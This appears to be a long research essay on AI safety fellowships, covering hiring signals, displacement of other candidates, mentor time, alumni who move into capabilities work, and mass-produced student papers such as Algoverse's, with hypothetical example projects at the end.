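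FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* advert lists a doctorate or several years of research experience among the things candidates "may have". FAR.AI tests applicants with a 72-minute programming assessment, a screening call, two one-hour interviews and a paid work trial of one or two weeks. Redwood Research looks for an interest in AI safety, communication skills and, for technical posts, experience with machine learning and software. It refers people who want a fellowship to MATS or Astra.

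Job advertisements describe who should apply, but employers may use other criteria to choose among applicants. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently from the start, and accepted either years of experience or a few impressive projects as evidence. BlueDot's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* goes further and says hiring managers call an excellent project one of the strongest signals. BlueDot has a reason to emphasise the value of such projects because it offers a course in which people do them.

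This seems to conflict with what employers told MATS, but a project and a reference can matter at different stages. A good project may lead a busy employer to read a stranger's application. The employer can then use interviews, tests and references to decide whether to hire that person.

Employers can also use interviews to check what a project shows about a candidate. *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview* advises candidates to expect questions about what they would do differently and which experiments they would have added. Candidates should be ready to explain and criticise their own design decisions. Someone who only carried out a mentor's instructions will find this harder than someone who made the decisions.

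### When everyone has a paper

A credential becomes less informative as more people get it. Suppose that a fifth of applicants are strong, and that 80 per cent of strong applicants and 10 per cent of weak ones have a paper. An applicant with a paper then has a 67 per cent chance of being strong. If fellowships expand until 95 per cent of strong applicants and 60 per cent of weak ones have a paper, that chance falls to 28 per cent, only a little above the 20 per cent for an applicant picked at random. But an applicant without a paper now has only a 3 per cent chance of being strong, so lacking a paper counts heavily against a candidate even though having one helps little.

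At least 2,000 people are expected to finish research fellowships in 2026, so the field may be moving in this direction. Joint authorship adds to the problem. A LASR Labs paper has three or four trainee authors, and an employer can't tell from the list of names which of them designed the experiments.

AI has similar consequences because it makes papers cheaper to write. Suppose half the candidates are strong, and AI cuts the cost of a paper in the earlier example by two-thirds, to $20,000 for strong candidates and $40,000 for weak ones. Weak candidates start writing papers because the extra $100,000 they would earn exceeds the $40,000 cost. Employers discover that people with papers are now worth only $150,000 on average and lower their offers to match. Weak candidates still write papers, because they are left with $110,000 after the cost, compared with $100,000 if they don't write one. A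 paper still costs weak candidates twice as much as strong ones, but employers can no longer use it to distinguish between them.

Something like this has already happened to cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models came into wide use, a letter one standard deviation more tailored to the job helped a bidder as much as cutting the price by $26. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In the paper's simulation of a market without this signal, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often.

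After Freelancer.com introduced its own AI tool for writing cover letters in April 2023, employers on the site turned to evidence that was harder to fake. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailored letters and replies from employers fell by 52 per cent, while the correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22 per cent. They point out that this may favour established workers over newcomers, who have no reputation yet.

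A research paper is harder to fake than a cover letter because it also needs an idea and experiments that work. Even so, there are signs that complex prose, a traditional clue to a paper's quality, is no longer reliable. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. Scientists who started using language models then posted 36 to 60 per cent more papers, depending on the preprint server. Papers written without AI were more likely to reach a journal or conference if their prose was more complex, but the reverse was true of AI-assisted papers.

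The team found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference. The team detected AI use from the wording of abstracts, which is unreliable, and early adopters may have differed from other researchers in other ways. The estimates of output also leave out papers in core AI subjects. But the data predate AI systems that can write and run much of an experiment, so the effect on papers today is probably larger.

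Making writing easier also has a benefit. The largest increases in output were among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write in a second language. If employers had been mistaking fluent English for good research, they can now judge some strong candidates more fairly. Kusumegi and colleagues worry, however, that reviewers who can no longer rely on the writing will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions.

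Alignment employers could respond by expecting better papers. If AI saves everyone two-thirds of the effort, a paper that would take three times as much work without AI would separate candidates as well as the old one did, but candidates would spend as much effort as before. AI may also help strong researchers more than weak ones. Interviewees told MATS Research that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it uncritically. If the same is true of experiments, the gap between good and mediocre papers could widen, but employers would have to read the papers closely to see it.

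Some employers now ask for this skill directly. The AI Security Institute requires candidates for its oversight research to be able to supervise AI agents and verify the quality of their work. An employer can test this in an afternoon by giving a candidate an AI-written analysis with several planted errors to find.

As papers lose value as a credential, mentors have more reason to let fellows make real decisions. A fellow who chose the question and changed course when an experiment failed can defend the project in an interview, and the mentor can give specifics in a reference. The paper may be weaker than if the mentor had made every decision, particularly in a 12-week project, but that matters less than it used to if employers trust the mentor's account more than the publication.

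Relying more on references would disadvantage people who have never worked with anyone employers trust, including most applicants whom fellowships reject. Paid work trials and anonymously marked tests would give them another way to show what they can do, though someone senior would still have to spend time judging the results.

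## What one more trained researcher is worth to the field

An employer can hire a well-trained fellow without the field gaining a researcher. If someone equally good would otherwise have taken the post, the fellow has only replaced that person, which economists call displacement.

### The average researcher and the next one

Suppose the field has 1,000 researchers whose work is worth 10,000 units altogether. Each is worth 10 units on average, but one more would not necessarily raise the total to 10,010. If W(n) is the total value of the work of n researchers, then:

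average value = W(n) ÷ n

value of one more = W(n + 1) − W(n)

One more trained researcher is usually worth less than the average researcher, because researchers tend to take the most promising questions first and have to share a limited number of supervisors. If the field's total output grew with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, one more would add about half the average. But the next person can be worth more than the average if they remove an obstacle for everyone else, for instance by leading a team that nobody else could lead.

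Employers' valuations don't show which case applies. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* describes a survey of about 25 organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The survey asked how much money would make up for a typical recent hire stopping work for three years, and the organisations gave very high figures. They also felt more constrained by a lack of talent than of funding. But their answers were about people they had already chosen and trained, who may be worth far more than the next applicant.

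### Posts that someone else would have filled

Suppose ten alumni of a fellowship get research posts. Four of them would have found such posts anyway, so the fellowship caused six placements. In four of those six cases, the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. The field has gained two researchers:

10 placements − 4 that would have happened anyway − 4 displacements = 2

A comparison of fellows with near-miss applicants can estimate how many fellows became researchers because of the fellowship, but not how many researchers the field gained. Displacement can even make the fellowship look better than it is. If a fellow beats a near-miss applicant to the only available job, the study records one success among the fellows and one failure among the near-miss applicants, although the field would have had one researcher either way.

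In its early years, 80,000 Hours put a lot of weight on replaceability. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but has a smaller true impact because another surgeon would probably have taken the job. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Benjamin Todd still thought the argument was good but gave it less weight, partly because a skilled job often stays empty when someone turns it down.

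Many cases fall between these two. If the second-choice candidate would have done the job 80 per cent as well, the fellow adds a fifth of the job's value. The second-choice candidate may then take another safety post and displace a third person, who displaces a fourth. Training the fellow adds a researcher to the field if this chain ends with someone filling a post that would have stayed empty, but not if it ends with someone leaving for another field.

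Economists have measured displacement directly in ordinary labour markets. *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) studied a programme that helped young, educated people in France find jobs. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job seekers to help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each market would get help. If the programme only moved jobs from some people to others, those without help should do worse in places where more of their competitors had it.

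Crépon and colleagues found that, after eight months, unemployed people who had been offered help finding work were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly at the expense of people without help, especially in weak labour markets and where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. The researchers concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

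Junior alignment researchers also compete mainly with other educated people, so displacement among them could be substantial. But the French programme helped people find existing jobs, while a fellowship may make someone good enough to fill a post that would otherwise stay empty, or to start an organisation that employs others. The experiment would be hard to repeat in alignment, because researchers apply for jobs across countries and the field doesn't have hundreds of separate labour markets.

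### A shortage of people or a shortage of posts

A newly trained researcher fills an empty post if organisations have money and supervisors but can't find good candidates. If they have more good candidates than they can employ, the new researcher mostly takes a post that another good candidate would have filled.

Junior researchers seem to face a shortage of posts. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 advertised roles at eight AI safety organisations on one day in June. Only about four of them (6 per cent) were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title. The sample is small and leaves out the leading AI companies, and organisations also fill posts without advertising them. Even so, four jobs is very few when at least 2,000 people are expected to finish research fellowships this year.

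In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS reported growth rates that suggest a similar imbalance. Applications from prospective MATS fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. At 1.25-fold growth, the field would need 8,000 researchers to add 2,000 in a year. It probably has fewer, although departures also open up posts, and some fellows return to their studies or do another fellowship.

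Kidd thinks many research agendas could use more researchers, and that the main constraints are too few training programmes and too few people founding organisations. A fellow who starts an organisation creates jobs instead of taking one. By 2023, three MATS alumni had started teams or organisations that were hiring, including Apollo Research. Kidd acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he runs a training programme and founded an organisation.

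The critic from Lightcone who had challenged Kidd on the quality of MATS fellows also disputed this argument. The critic wrote that large organisations such as Anthropic could already absorb a great many safety researchers if the aim were only to employ more of them, but thought that would often do harm. The critic also warned that expansion attracts people who feel entitled to funding and try to game the selection process, which makes everyone harder to judge. Kidd replied that MATS had raised its standards for four years without much pressure from rejected applicants. If the critic is right, an extra trainee could harm the field by making good candidates harder to find.

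### Which people are scarce

Weronika Żurek's spring 2026 review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, suggests that the field is short of people for some kinds of work and short of posts for others. Fellowships supply many junior researchers, but organisations struggle to find research managers, grantmakers, experienced operations staff and senior researchers who can supervise the junior ones. Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, who distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and sometimes pass up promising opportunities because they lack time.

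One more person in these roles can create openings for others. A good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers, and a grantmaker might fund a new organisation. Żurek therefore thinks new training programmes would still be valuable if they recruited more experienced people or prepared people for roles that remain hard to fill.

Kairos went further in April 2026, arguing that generalists (people who run programmes, projects and organisations) had become scarcer than researchers. It has since seen many more people move from research into this work, and MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders, so the gap may already be narrowing. Kairos has a stake in the argument because it helps run a residency for generalists.

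Żurek's review isn't fully independent support for this view. She had been around AI safety for four months when she published it, and she warns that she relied heavily on material from MATS and from grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. She also found almost no public information about policy organisations' hiring needs and no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

The shortage may be partly due to where organisations look for candidates. Żurek reports that many generalist posts attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations, and that people with experience of building a field barely exist outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, Żurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no common job title or professional community. Another reader found the claim astounding, since environmental, labour and health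 movements employ many thousands of organisers. If employers could recruit these organisers and teach them about AI in a few months, the shortage would be much easier to fix than it seems.

A research project can still prepare someone for a scarce role. Żurek notes that a research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, and some people have become grantmakers straight after graduate school. But a project that mainly teaches a fellow to run experiments adds to the most plentiful kind of talent. A mentor who wants to meet the field's current needs could let a fellow coordinate a team, write a funding proposal or supervise a less experienced trainee.

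### What data would settle the question

Organisations already have most of the information needed to tell the two kinds of shortage apart.

| Evidence | If people are scarce | If posts are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Length of vacancies | Posts stay open for months | Employers fill posts quickly |
| Repeated advertisements | The same post reappears | Few posts reappear |
| Reasons for failed searches | No candidate was good enough | Money or supervision ran out |
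| The second-choice candidate | The employer would have left the post empty | The employer would gladly have hired them |

The last row measures displacement most directly. An employer could record the answer in a minute after each hire, while they still remember the alternatives.

Job advertisements could provide some of the rest. Żurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed three years of AI safety and security posts from the 80,000 Hours job board. She focused on the skills employers wanted, but similar records could show how long advertisements stay up and how often they return. Researchers would also need to ask employers the reasons, since a growing organisation may repeat an advertisement, and one that has given up on filling a post may remove it.

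Some of the data could be read two ways. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines (+ Interactive Visual!)* describes skilled people who want to work in AI safety but can't find a suitable role, and calls this an "employment marketplace failure". If employers are also failing to fill jobs these people could do, better matching would help more than further training.

### The cost of a mentor's time

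Because experienced researchers are scarce, the field may lose more from the hours they spend on trainees than from the money it spends on stipends. In MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, 20 mentors supervised 63 fellows, or about three each. Suppose a mentor spends three hours a week on each of three fellows for 12 weeks, including meetings, reading drafts and answering messages. That is 108 hours, or 2.7 full working weeks, that she could have spent on her own research.

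If an hour of her research is worth five hours of a new researcher's, the field gives up the equivalent of 13.5 weeks of a new researcher's work. Suppose also that it takes 20 fellows to produce the ten placements in the earlier example, and so the two additional researchers. Her three fellows then add 0.3 of a researcher on average, and each additional researcher would have to work for about ten months to make up for the mentoring time. If her research is worth 50 times as much as a new researcher's, this rises to nearly nine years. A programme should therefore worry much more about the time of its few best mentors than about mentoring in general.

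This calculation leaves out the help that mentors get from fellows. A fellow who runs experiments that the mentor wanted anyway may save the mentor more time than their meetings take. Kidd reports that applications to mentor at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year, which suggests that many researchers expect to benefit. MATS accepted only 27 per cent of mentor applicants in winter 2026, so it has plenty of willing mentors, even if it considers few of them good enough.

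Mentoring fellows may also take time away from supervising someone else. Hiring managers told MATS Research in interviews that a lack of supervisors limited how many junior people they could employ. If a senior researcher takes on two fellows and her organisation therefore postpones hiring a junior researcher, the fellowship has displaced someone before its fellows look for jobs.

Training can repay these costs if some trainees become mentors themselves. Let R be the number of new mentors that one mentor produces over her career, counting only people who would not otherwise have become mentors:

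R = trainees supervised × share who become mentors because of the training

A mentor who supervises three fellows a year for five years has 15 trainees. R is the number of them who become mentors because of the training. If R is 1, she has replaced herself, and if R is 2, the number of mentors doubles with each generation. R could fall below 1, and the number of mentors shrink, if the best alumni prefer their own research or join companies that leave them no time to mentor.

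Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, makes a similar case for bringing people into the field. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026), she points out that someone can almost double their lifetime impact by persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety. This assumes the friend would not have joined anyway and the persuasion takes little time.

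As evidence that such efforts work, Bergal cites a 2023 survey of people doing, or likely to do, important work on catastrophic risks. Sixty per cent said that a programme or organisation her team funded was one of the four main influences on their careers. But some of them might have done the same work without that influence, and the survey didn't cover people who took part in the same programmes and did something else.

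Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represented two approaches to getting more safety research done. He thought it very unclear which was better, but said MATS looked at least competitive. He has little reason to flatter MATS, since Redwood chose to do research directly.

### When a few trainees produce most of the value

A programme can be worthwhile even if its typical graduate adds almost nothing. Suppose that, of 100 fellows, 90 contribute no more to the field than they would have without the programme, nine contribute 5 extra units each, and one contributes 300 extra. The programme adds 345 units, or 3.45 per fellow, although the median is zero. If each place costs 2 units, the programme is worth 145 units more than it costs. Without the top fellow and that fellow's place, it would lose 153 units.

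Kairos assumes that returns to talent are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for much of the total value, and it concentrates on the people it considers most promising, perhaps the top tenth of SPAR mentees and the top 30 per cent of the university organisers it supports.

The argument makes several assumptions that a funder should check:

- The programme has to cause the exceptional contribution. The best fellows are also the likeliest to succeed without help, so it isn't enough that a few researchers produce most of the good work.
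- Organisers can't identify the exceptional fellow beforehand. If they could, they would do better to train that person alone, unless the fellow learns a lot from the others.
- More places have to bring in more exceptional people. If the strongest applicants already get in, a second hundred fellows could resemble the 99 and lose money.

A single cohort gives little information about any of this. If one fellow in 100 is exceptional, a cohort of 60 has only a 45 per cent chance of including one, so a good programme will often look like a failure.

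Harm can be heavy-tailed too. If one former trainee founds a company that makes AI more powerful, the harm could outweigh the good done by many others who do modestly useful safety research.

### Trainees who go on to make AI more capable

The skills that alignment projects teach are also useful for building more powerful AI, which the field calls capabilities work. In the comments on *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a reader asked Christopher Clay how many of the fellows in his dataset had gone into capabilities work. His rough estimate was that about 30 of them, or 4.5 per cent, worked at leading AI companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some of them may work on policy or security, so the figure could overstate the number doing capabilities work at those companies. It also leaves out capabilities work elsewhere.

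Figures from MATS differ on how many alumni work on capabilities. In its 2024 alumni survey, 1.4 per cent of respondents, or one person, worked on capabilities, compared with 78 per cent on alignment. Someone from MATS later wrote in the discussion of Bergal's essay that data tracking alumni over time showed about eight in safety roles for every one in capabilities. The survey's capabilities share was much smaller, perhaps because alumni who had left safety were less likely to respond.

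With eight safety placements for every capabilities placement, the programme does net harm only if one capabilities researcher does more damage than eight safety researchers do good. But this ratio counts placements rather than additional researchers, and displacement may be greater in safety, where posts are scarce, than at fast-growing AI companies. If only a fifth of the safety placements are real additions, as in the earlier example, eight placements add 1.6 researchers. If the one capabilities placement is a real addition, the ratio falls to 1.6 to one.

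MATS argued in 2023 that it wasn't responsible for most of its fellows' moves into capabilities work. The median fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and most would probably have worked in AI anyway. If so, training a fellow who ends up in capabilities does little extra harm, while a fellow who would have gone into capabilities but chooses safety adds to safety research and takes a researcher away from capabilities. MATS also said that it paid less than industry internships and required applicants to engage with safety questions, which should discourage people who only want a job in AI.

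MATS also argued that safety is more neglected than capabilities research. It guessed that one more fellow working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy problems left and most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation. The person from MATS who gave the eight-to-one ratio now thinks the figure is closer to 100, though they don't consider 10 unreasonable. Neither figure was measured. A former fellow at a leading AI company may also speed up AI much more than the median capabilities researcher does.

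A commenter on Bergal's essay illustrated the argument about neglect with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The programme helps if safety depends on the balance between the two groups, but it may do harm if the main problem is how fast AI is advancing, because 500 more people are advancing it.

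A reader of Kairos's funding announcement argued that if political action is what the field most needs, better safety research could let companies move faster and make things worse. Someone who runs a university AI safety group replied that Kairos screens for people who care about the risks, teaches them to think about whether to work at the companies, and also supports policy work. The reader wanted something more direct, such as a serious programme to encourage people to leave jobs where they were making the situation worse.

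Another commenter on Bergal's essay suggested that efforts to build the field had already done more harm than good because they had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bergal replied that anyone who counts those companies as a harm should also count the wider movement concerned about catastrophic risks as a benefit. If AI had advanced more slowly without that movement, she doubted that the world would have used the extra time well. She also expects training programmes to speed up AI much less in future, because so many people and so much money now go into AI for other reasons.

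Her last point is the most relevant to a fellowship deciding whether to expand, because it concerns the effect of another cohort rather than of earlier recruitment. But it is weaker for the few trainees who might become leaders at an AI company or start one. A programme could learn more about this risk by recording what each alumnus works on as well as who employs them.

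## When training value hides a weak project

It takes years to find out whether a fellowship added good researchers to the field, but an experienced colleague can often tell within months whether a project's experiments support its conclusions. A mentor whose project found little can therefore say that it was good training, and nobody can yet show otherwise. The mentor may be right, but could just as easily say the same about a project that taught its fellow nothing.

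Suppose a fifth of a programme's projects produce a useful finding and mentors describe all the others as good training. Every project then counts as a success. Suppose half of the projects without a useful finding did teach their fellows a lot. Because mentors say this about all of them, the chance that it is true of any one is still 50 per cent. A funder would learn more from a test that the mentor chose at the start. If fellows pass it 80 per cent of the time after a project that taught them a lot, and 20 per cent of the time after one that didn't, a pass raises the chance that the project taught them a lot to 80 per cent and a failure lowers it to 20 per cent.

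### Three forms of masking

A mentor can change a project's stated purpose after the results disappoint. Suppose a fellow starts a project in June to test a method for catching deceptive models. By September the method has caught nothing, and the mentor tells the funder that the fellow got excellent practice in designing experiments. If practice had been the aim in June, the mentor would probably have run the project differently, for example by letting the fellow design the first experiment and leaving time for a second attempt. The fellow may still have learnt a lot, but the mentor's new description isn't evidence of that.

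People can also count one benefit several times. Suppose a fellowship adds 6 units of value to a fellow's later work. Of these, 3 come from contacts and workshops that every fellow gets, 2 from advice the mentor would have given on any project, and 1 from working on this question. The programme reports all 6 units to its funder, the mentor cites them in a grant application, and both use them to justify the project. But the fellow would have gained 5 of those units by working on a different question, so the choice of question accounts for only 1.

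Counting this way also makes the resources spent look small. Suppose the mentor's time is worth 3 units, the stipend and staff 4, and the computing 2. Each is less than the 6 units the project returns, so the mentor, the programme and the company that donates the computing can all conclude that taking part was worthwhile. Any one of them is right if the other two have already committed their shares and the fellowship would collapse without the third. But together they spent 9 units to get 6, a loss that appears only when someone adds up all three contributions.

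A mentor is usually choosing between two research questions, like projects A and B earlier, so the relevant alternative to a weak project is the next idea on the mentor's list. Nearly every project looks worthwhile compared with no project at all, because almost any 12 weeks of supervised research teach more than 12 weeks of nothing. Sometimes that is the right comparison, for instance for a school student who doesn't know any researchers and would otherwise have no project.

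### What each party gets from a weak project

Training value can hide a weak project without anyone being dishonest. Even if nobody uses the project's finding, mentors can get help with their research agenda, fellows can get a paper, programmes can get papers and alumni to count, and funders can get a placement rate.

Mentors come closest to needing a good finding, because they want results that help their agenda, but that help is worth little if the agenda leads nowhere. Fellows need something to show employers, and a tidy result on a minor question serves them better than a failed attempt at a major one. Most fellows move on before anyone knows whether their result was useful.

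Programmes depend on volunteer mentors, and good ones are scarce, so staff have a reason to hesitate to tell a mentor that a project is weak. Rapid growth makes it harder to speak up. Kairos plans to hire research managers for SPAR to support newer and less experienced mentors. These managers could also question weak projects if Kairos made that part of their job. A commenter on Kairos's funding announcement guessed that it was overestimating how clear the criteria for success were in its many new activities, but admitted knowing little about how Kairos works internally.

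In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe touched on why academics were taking up interpretability research. Transformer quotes their answer: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." They were partly joking, since they also mentioned free pizza, but a project can meet both needs whatever its results.

### Mass-produced student papers

These incentives are easier to see when a company sells the training. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported on Algoverse, which mentors school and university students in AI research. Landymore's *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say* summarises the newspaper's findings. Algoverse charges each student $3,325 for a 12-week online course, during which it expects them to submit work to AI conferences. Its founder, Kevin Zhu, had recently finished a bachelor's degree at Berkeley. He claimed 113 papers that year, including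 89 at that week's NeurIPS, and many of his students were co-authors. Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer science professor, called the papers a "disaster" and said that Zhu could not have contributed meaningfully to them.

*AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers* (General, 2026) mentions an unusually varied set of topics, including locating nomadic herders in sub-Saharan Africa, evaluating skin lesions and translating Indonesian dialects. Each normally requires specialist knowledge and carefully prepared data.

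Algoverse's own announcements confirm the scale but make the achievement look more modest. In late October Algoverse (2025) reported 60 papers by 230 students at NeurIPS, up from 7 a year earlier, and expected more, so 89 by December is plausible. The accompanying list groups the papers by workshop and has 54 different titles, nine of which appear under two workshops. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with their own reviewers and usually lower standards than the main programme. Algoverse (2024) had called the previous year's acceptances workshop papers, but the 2025 announcement didn't make the distinction and described NeurIPS publications as groundbreaking.

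Farid's doubts about authorship are reasonable. If Zhu had spent 2,000 hours that year working only on these papers, he would have had less than 18 hours for each, and he was also running a company. The organisers of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, find it hard to imagine how one person could contribute meaningfully to even 20 submissions. Farid also said he was fairly convinced that AI tools had done all the work. Zhu would not confirm or deny to the *Guardian* that AI had written the papers, but said his teams sometimes used language models to copy-edit or clarify the writing.

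Zhu gave a fuller reply in an online discussion of AI safety programmes. He wrote that tuition pays for mentoring and computing, and that many students have no realistic way into a university laboratory. Algoverse charges a fraction of the price of programmes such as Veritas AI, gives substantial scholarships, and has taught students from Egypt, Nepal and Ethiopia. He said that its papers had to meet the same standard as everyone else's and were a "rounding error" in the growth of submissions, and he called the *Guardian*'s narrative misleading. He added that much of the paid programme's research concerns AI safety, and that Algoverse also runs a separate, free AI safety fellowship funded by philanthropic organisations.

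Someone who had considered applying was unconvinced, and in *If one program gives off feelings* counted Zhu as a co-author on 10 of the 223 papers at one NeurIPS workshop, or 4.5 per cent. Both are right, using different totals. All 113 papers would equal about half a per cent of that year's submissions to the main NeurIPS programme, so Algoverse can't be the reason the big conferences are overloaded. But one company can take up a noticeable share of the reviewers' time at a single workshop.

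The critic estimated that a student had about a 70 per cent chance of getting a workshop paper. If that is right, an employer or university can learn little about a student from the paper. The critic also looked for a public statement of what Coefficient Giving expected from funding Algoverse, or what had come of it, and found none. It is fair to ask any funder for such a statement, although the paid programme's papers are weak evidence about the free fellowship.

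Zhu's point about the acceptance bar answers a charge of favouritism, but workshop reviewers judge papers, and a team of four can write an acceptable one even if one member understands very little of it. The machine learning journal TMLR recently asked some authors what problem their paper addressed, what a symbol meant, and which part of the text supported a claim in the abstract. Some couldn't answer, according to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A course could ask each student the same questions separately, and the answers would be better evidence of learning than an acceptance.

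Paid programmes may still teach well. In *From first lines of code to peer-reviewed science*, Gonzales describes teaching at Veritas AI, where some students move from introductory courses to their own projects. The student takes charge of the question, then works with a mentor on the methods, the experiments and what the results mean. This is a teacher's account of their own programme, but many alignment fellows have less say over their research question.

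Without Algoverse, many of Zhu's students might have done no research at all. But Algoverse could have offered the same 12 weeks of mentoring and submitted a paper only when a mentor thought other researchers would want to read it. Students would have kept the access Zhu describes and probably most of the learning. They would have lost a deadline and, in many cases, the publication, which may be what some of them are paying for.

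### The cost to reviewers

Submissions to the main NeurIPS programme rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The conference needed 20,518 reviewers, and the chairs warned that recruiting on this scale assigns more papers to inexperienced reviewers and makes decisions noisier. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or just over four per reviewer. Hiemstra (2026) put submissions for the following year's conference at 60,000, though this is not an official count.

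Trainees account for only part of the growth in submissions, much of which came before AI tools could contribute substantially to research. But about a fifth of the submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author qualified to review for the conference, and roughly 3,000 of these went to full review without supplying any reviewers. At four reviews per paper and three hours per review, that is 36,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work.

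In the formula for a project's worth, C should include the reviewers' hours, even though other researchers supply them, not the trainee or the programme. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, describes a journal that turned away his team's manuscript without review because it had more submissions than it could handle.

Trainees do learn from reviewers' comments, but a programme that relies on those comments is using the reviewers as unpaid mentors. It could first ask its own mentors to review the papers of one another's fellows, and submit only those that pass. Conference comments also may not be an expert's own opinion. At ICML 2026, a large conference, the organisers banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited help. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that 22.5 per cent of the surveyed reviewers under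 the ban used a model regardless. The choice of policy made almost no difference to which papers were accepted, so reviewers' use of models may matter more to trainees who want an expert's criticism than to authors who want a decision.

Interpretability, a popular subject with alignment trainees, has the same problem on a smaller scale. The chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop saw submissions more than double in the seven months before its ICML 2026 edition, and they thought a noticeable share looked like "AI slop". The complaint does not apply to the eight Algoverse papers, two of them spotlights, that appeared at the previous edition.

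Conferences have begun to discourage weak submissions. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, warns against submitting many small variations on one theme. A single abusive paper can lead ICML to reject every submission by any of its authors, so group leaders have a strong reason to read what their students submit. ICLR now limits each author to one paper on which no author is qualified to review. This rule will affect self-taught teams much more than fellows who have an established mentor as a co-author. ICLR's organisers admit that it may also tempt qualified reviewers to add their names to papers they didn't work on.

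### When a weak-looking project deserves a defence

A failed project can teach a great deal. If a fellow expects a monitoring method to work, finds that it doesn't, and can show why, they have practised most of what research involves, and the result may save another team the same effort. They learn much less from an experiment that was ambiguous because nobody planned a control, unless someone points out the mistake. Failure is therefore easiest to defend when the question was good and the answer disappointing. If neither a positive nor a negative result would have been useful, the mentor chose a poor project.

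Beginners need questions they can finish, and nobody should criticise a first exercise for discovering nothing new. But the exercise's value to a beginner doesn't justify submitting it to a conference, or assigning a similar one to a fellow who already has several papers.

Exploratory work is harder to judge because it often looks weak at the start. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of the 2026 submissions that had no qualified reviewer among their authors. It accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with such an author. But its organisers found many excellent papers in this group, which a blanket ban would have excluded. A mentor can fairly ask for patience in the second week by explaining what the project might find and what would make them abandon it, but by the tenth week they should have some results.

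Strict standards can drive learners away. In the Dutch grant competition, people who narrowly missed an award were much less likely to apply for the next one, and harsh public criticism could discourage a beginner in the same way. This is a strong reason not to demand important findings from trainees. Mentors should still have to justify the projects they choose, which are many of them, and they can do so without exposing the trainee to criticism.

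### Five checks on a training claim

A mentor can make a training claim testable by writing half a page before the project starts.

1. Name the skill. Any project provides "research experience", but "designing a control that separates two explanations" is specific enough to test. The mentor should also explain why this trainee needs it.
2. Say who will judge the skill, and how. The judge should be someone other than the mentor, and should look at work the trainee did alone, because a joint paper may mostly show what the mentor can do.
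3. Name a better project that wasn't available, and say why. The trainee might lack access to a model or a skill that the better project needs. If the mentor simply had no time to prepare it, the programme may be able to help.
4. Tell the trainee and the funder the same thing about the project's purpose. Trainees can't decide whether the project is worth three months of their time if they think its main value is a finding that the mentor doesn't expect to matter.
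5. Set a date to stop if neither findings nor learning have appeared. Without one, a project usually runs until the paper is finished, and by then everyone has a reason to call it a success.

Mentors could get round the first check by naming a skill the trainee already has, so the judge needs a sample of the trainee's work from the beginning of the project as well as the end. If the project also teaches something nobody planned, the mentor should report it separately, because mentors can find something to mention after almost any project.

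Maya and Tom are hypothetical researchers in the same fellowship. Maya is a good programmer who has never had to separate rival explanations of a result. Her mentor asks her to study a lie detector for language models, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. She must find out whether it responds to lying or only to stories about dishonest people. Tom has already published two evaluations of language models. His mentor asks him to run an existing test for flattery on ten more models.

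| Check | Maya's lie detector | Tom's flattery test |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Designing controls | "Research experience" |
| Judge | An outside researcher compares plans she wrote alone in weeks 1 and 12, without knowing which is which | The reviewers at a workshop |
| Better project | The same study on a company's unreleased model, which she can't use | None named, though the mentor has a harder question about whether training removes flattery or only hides it |
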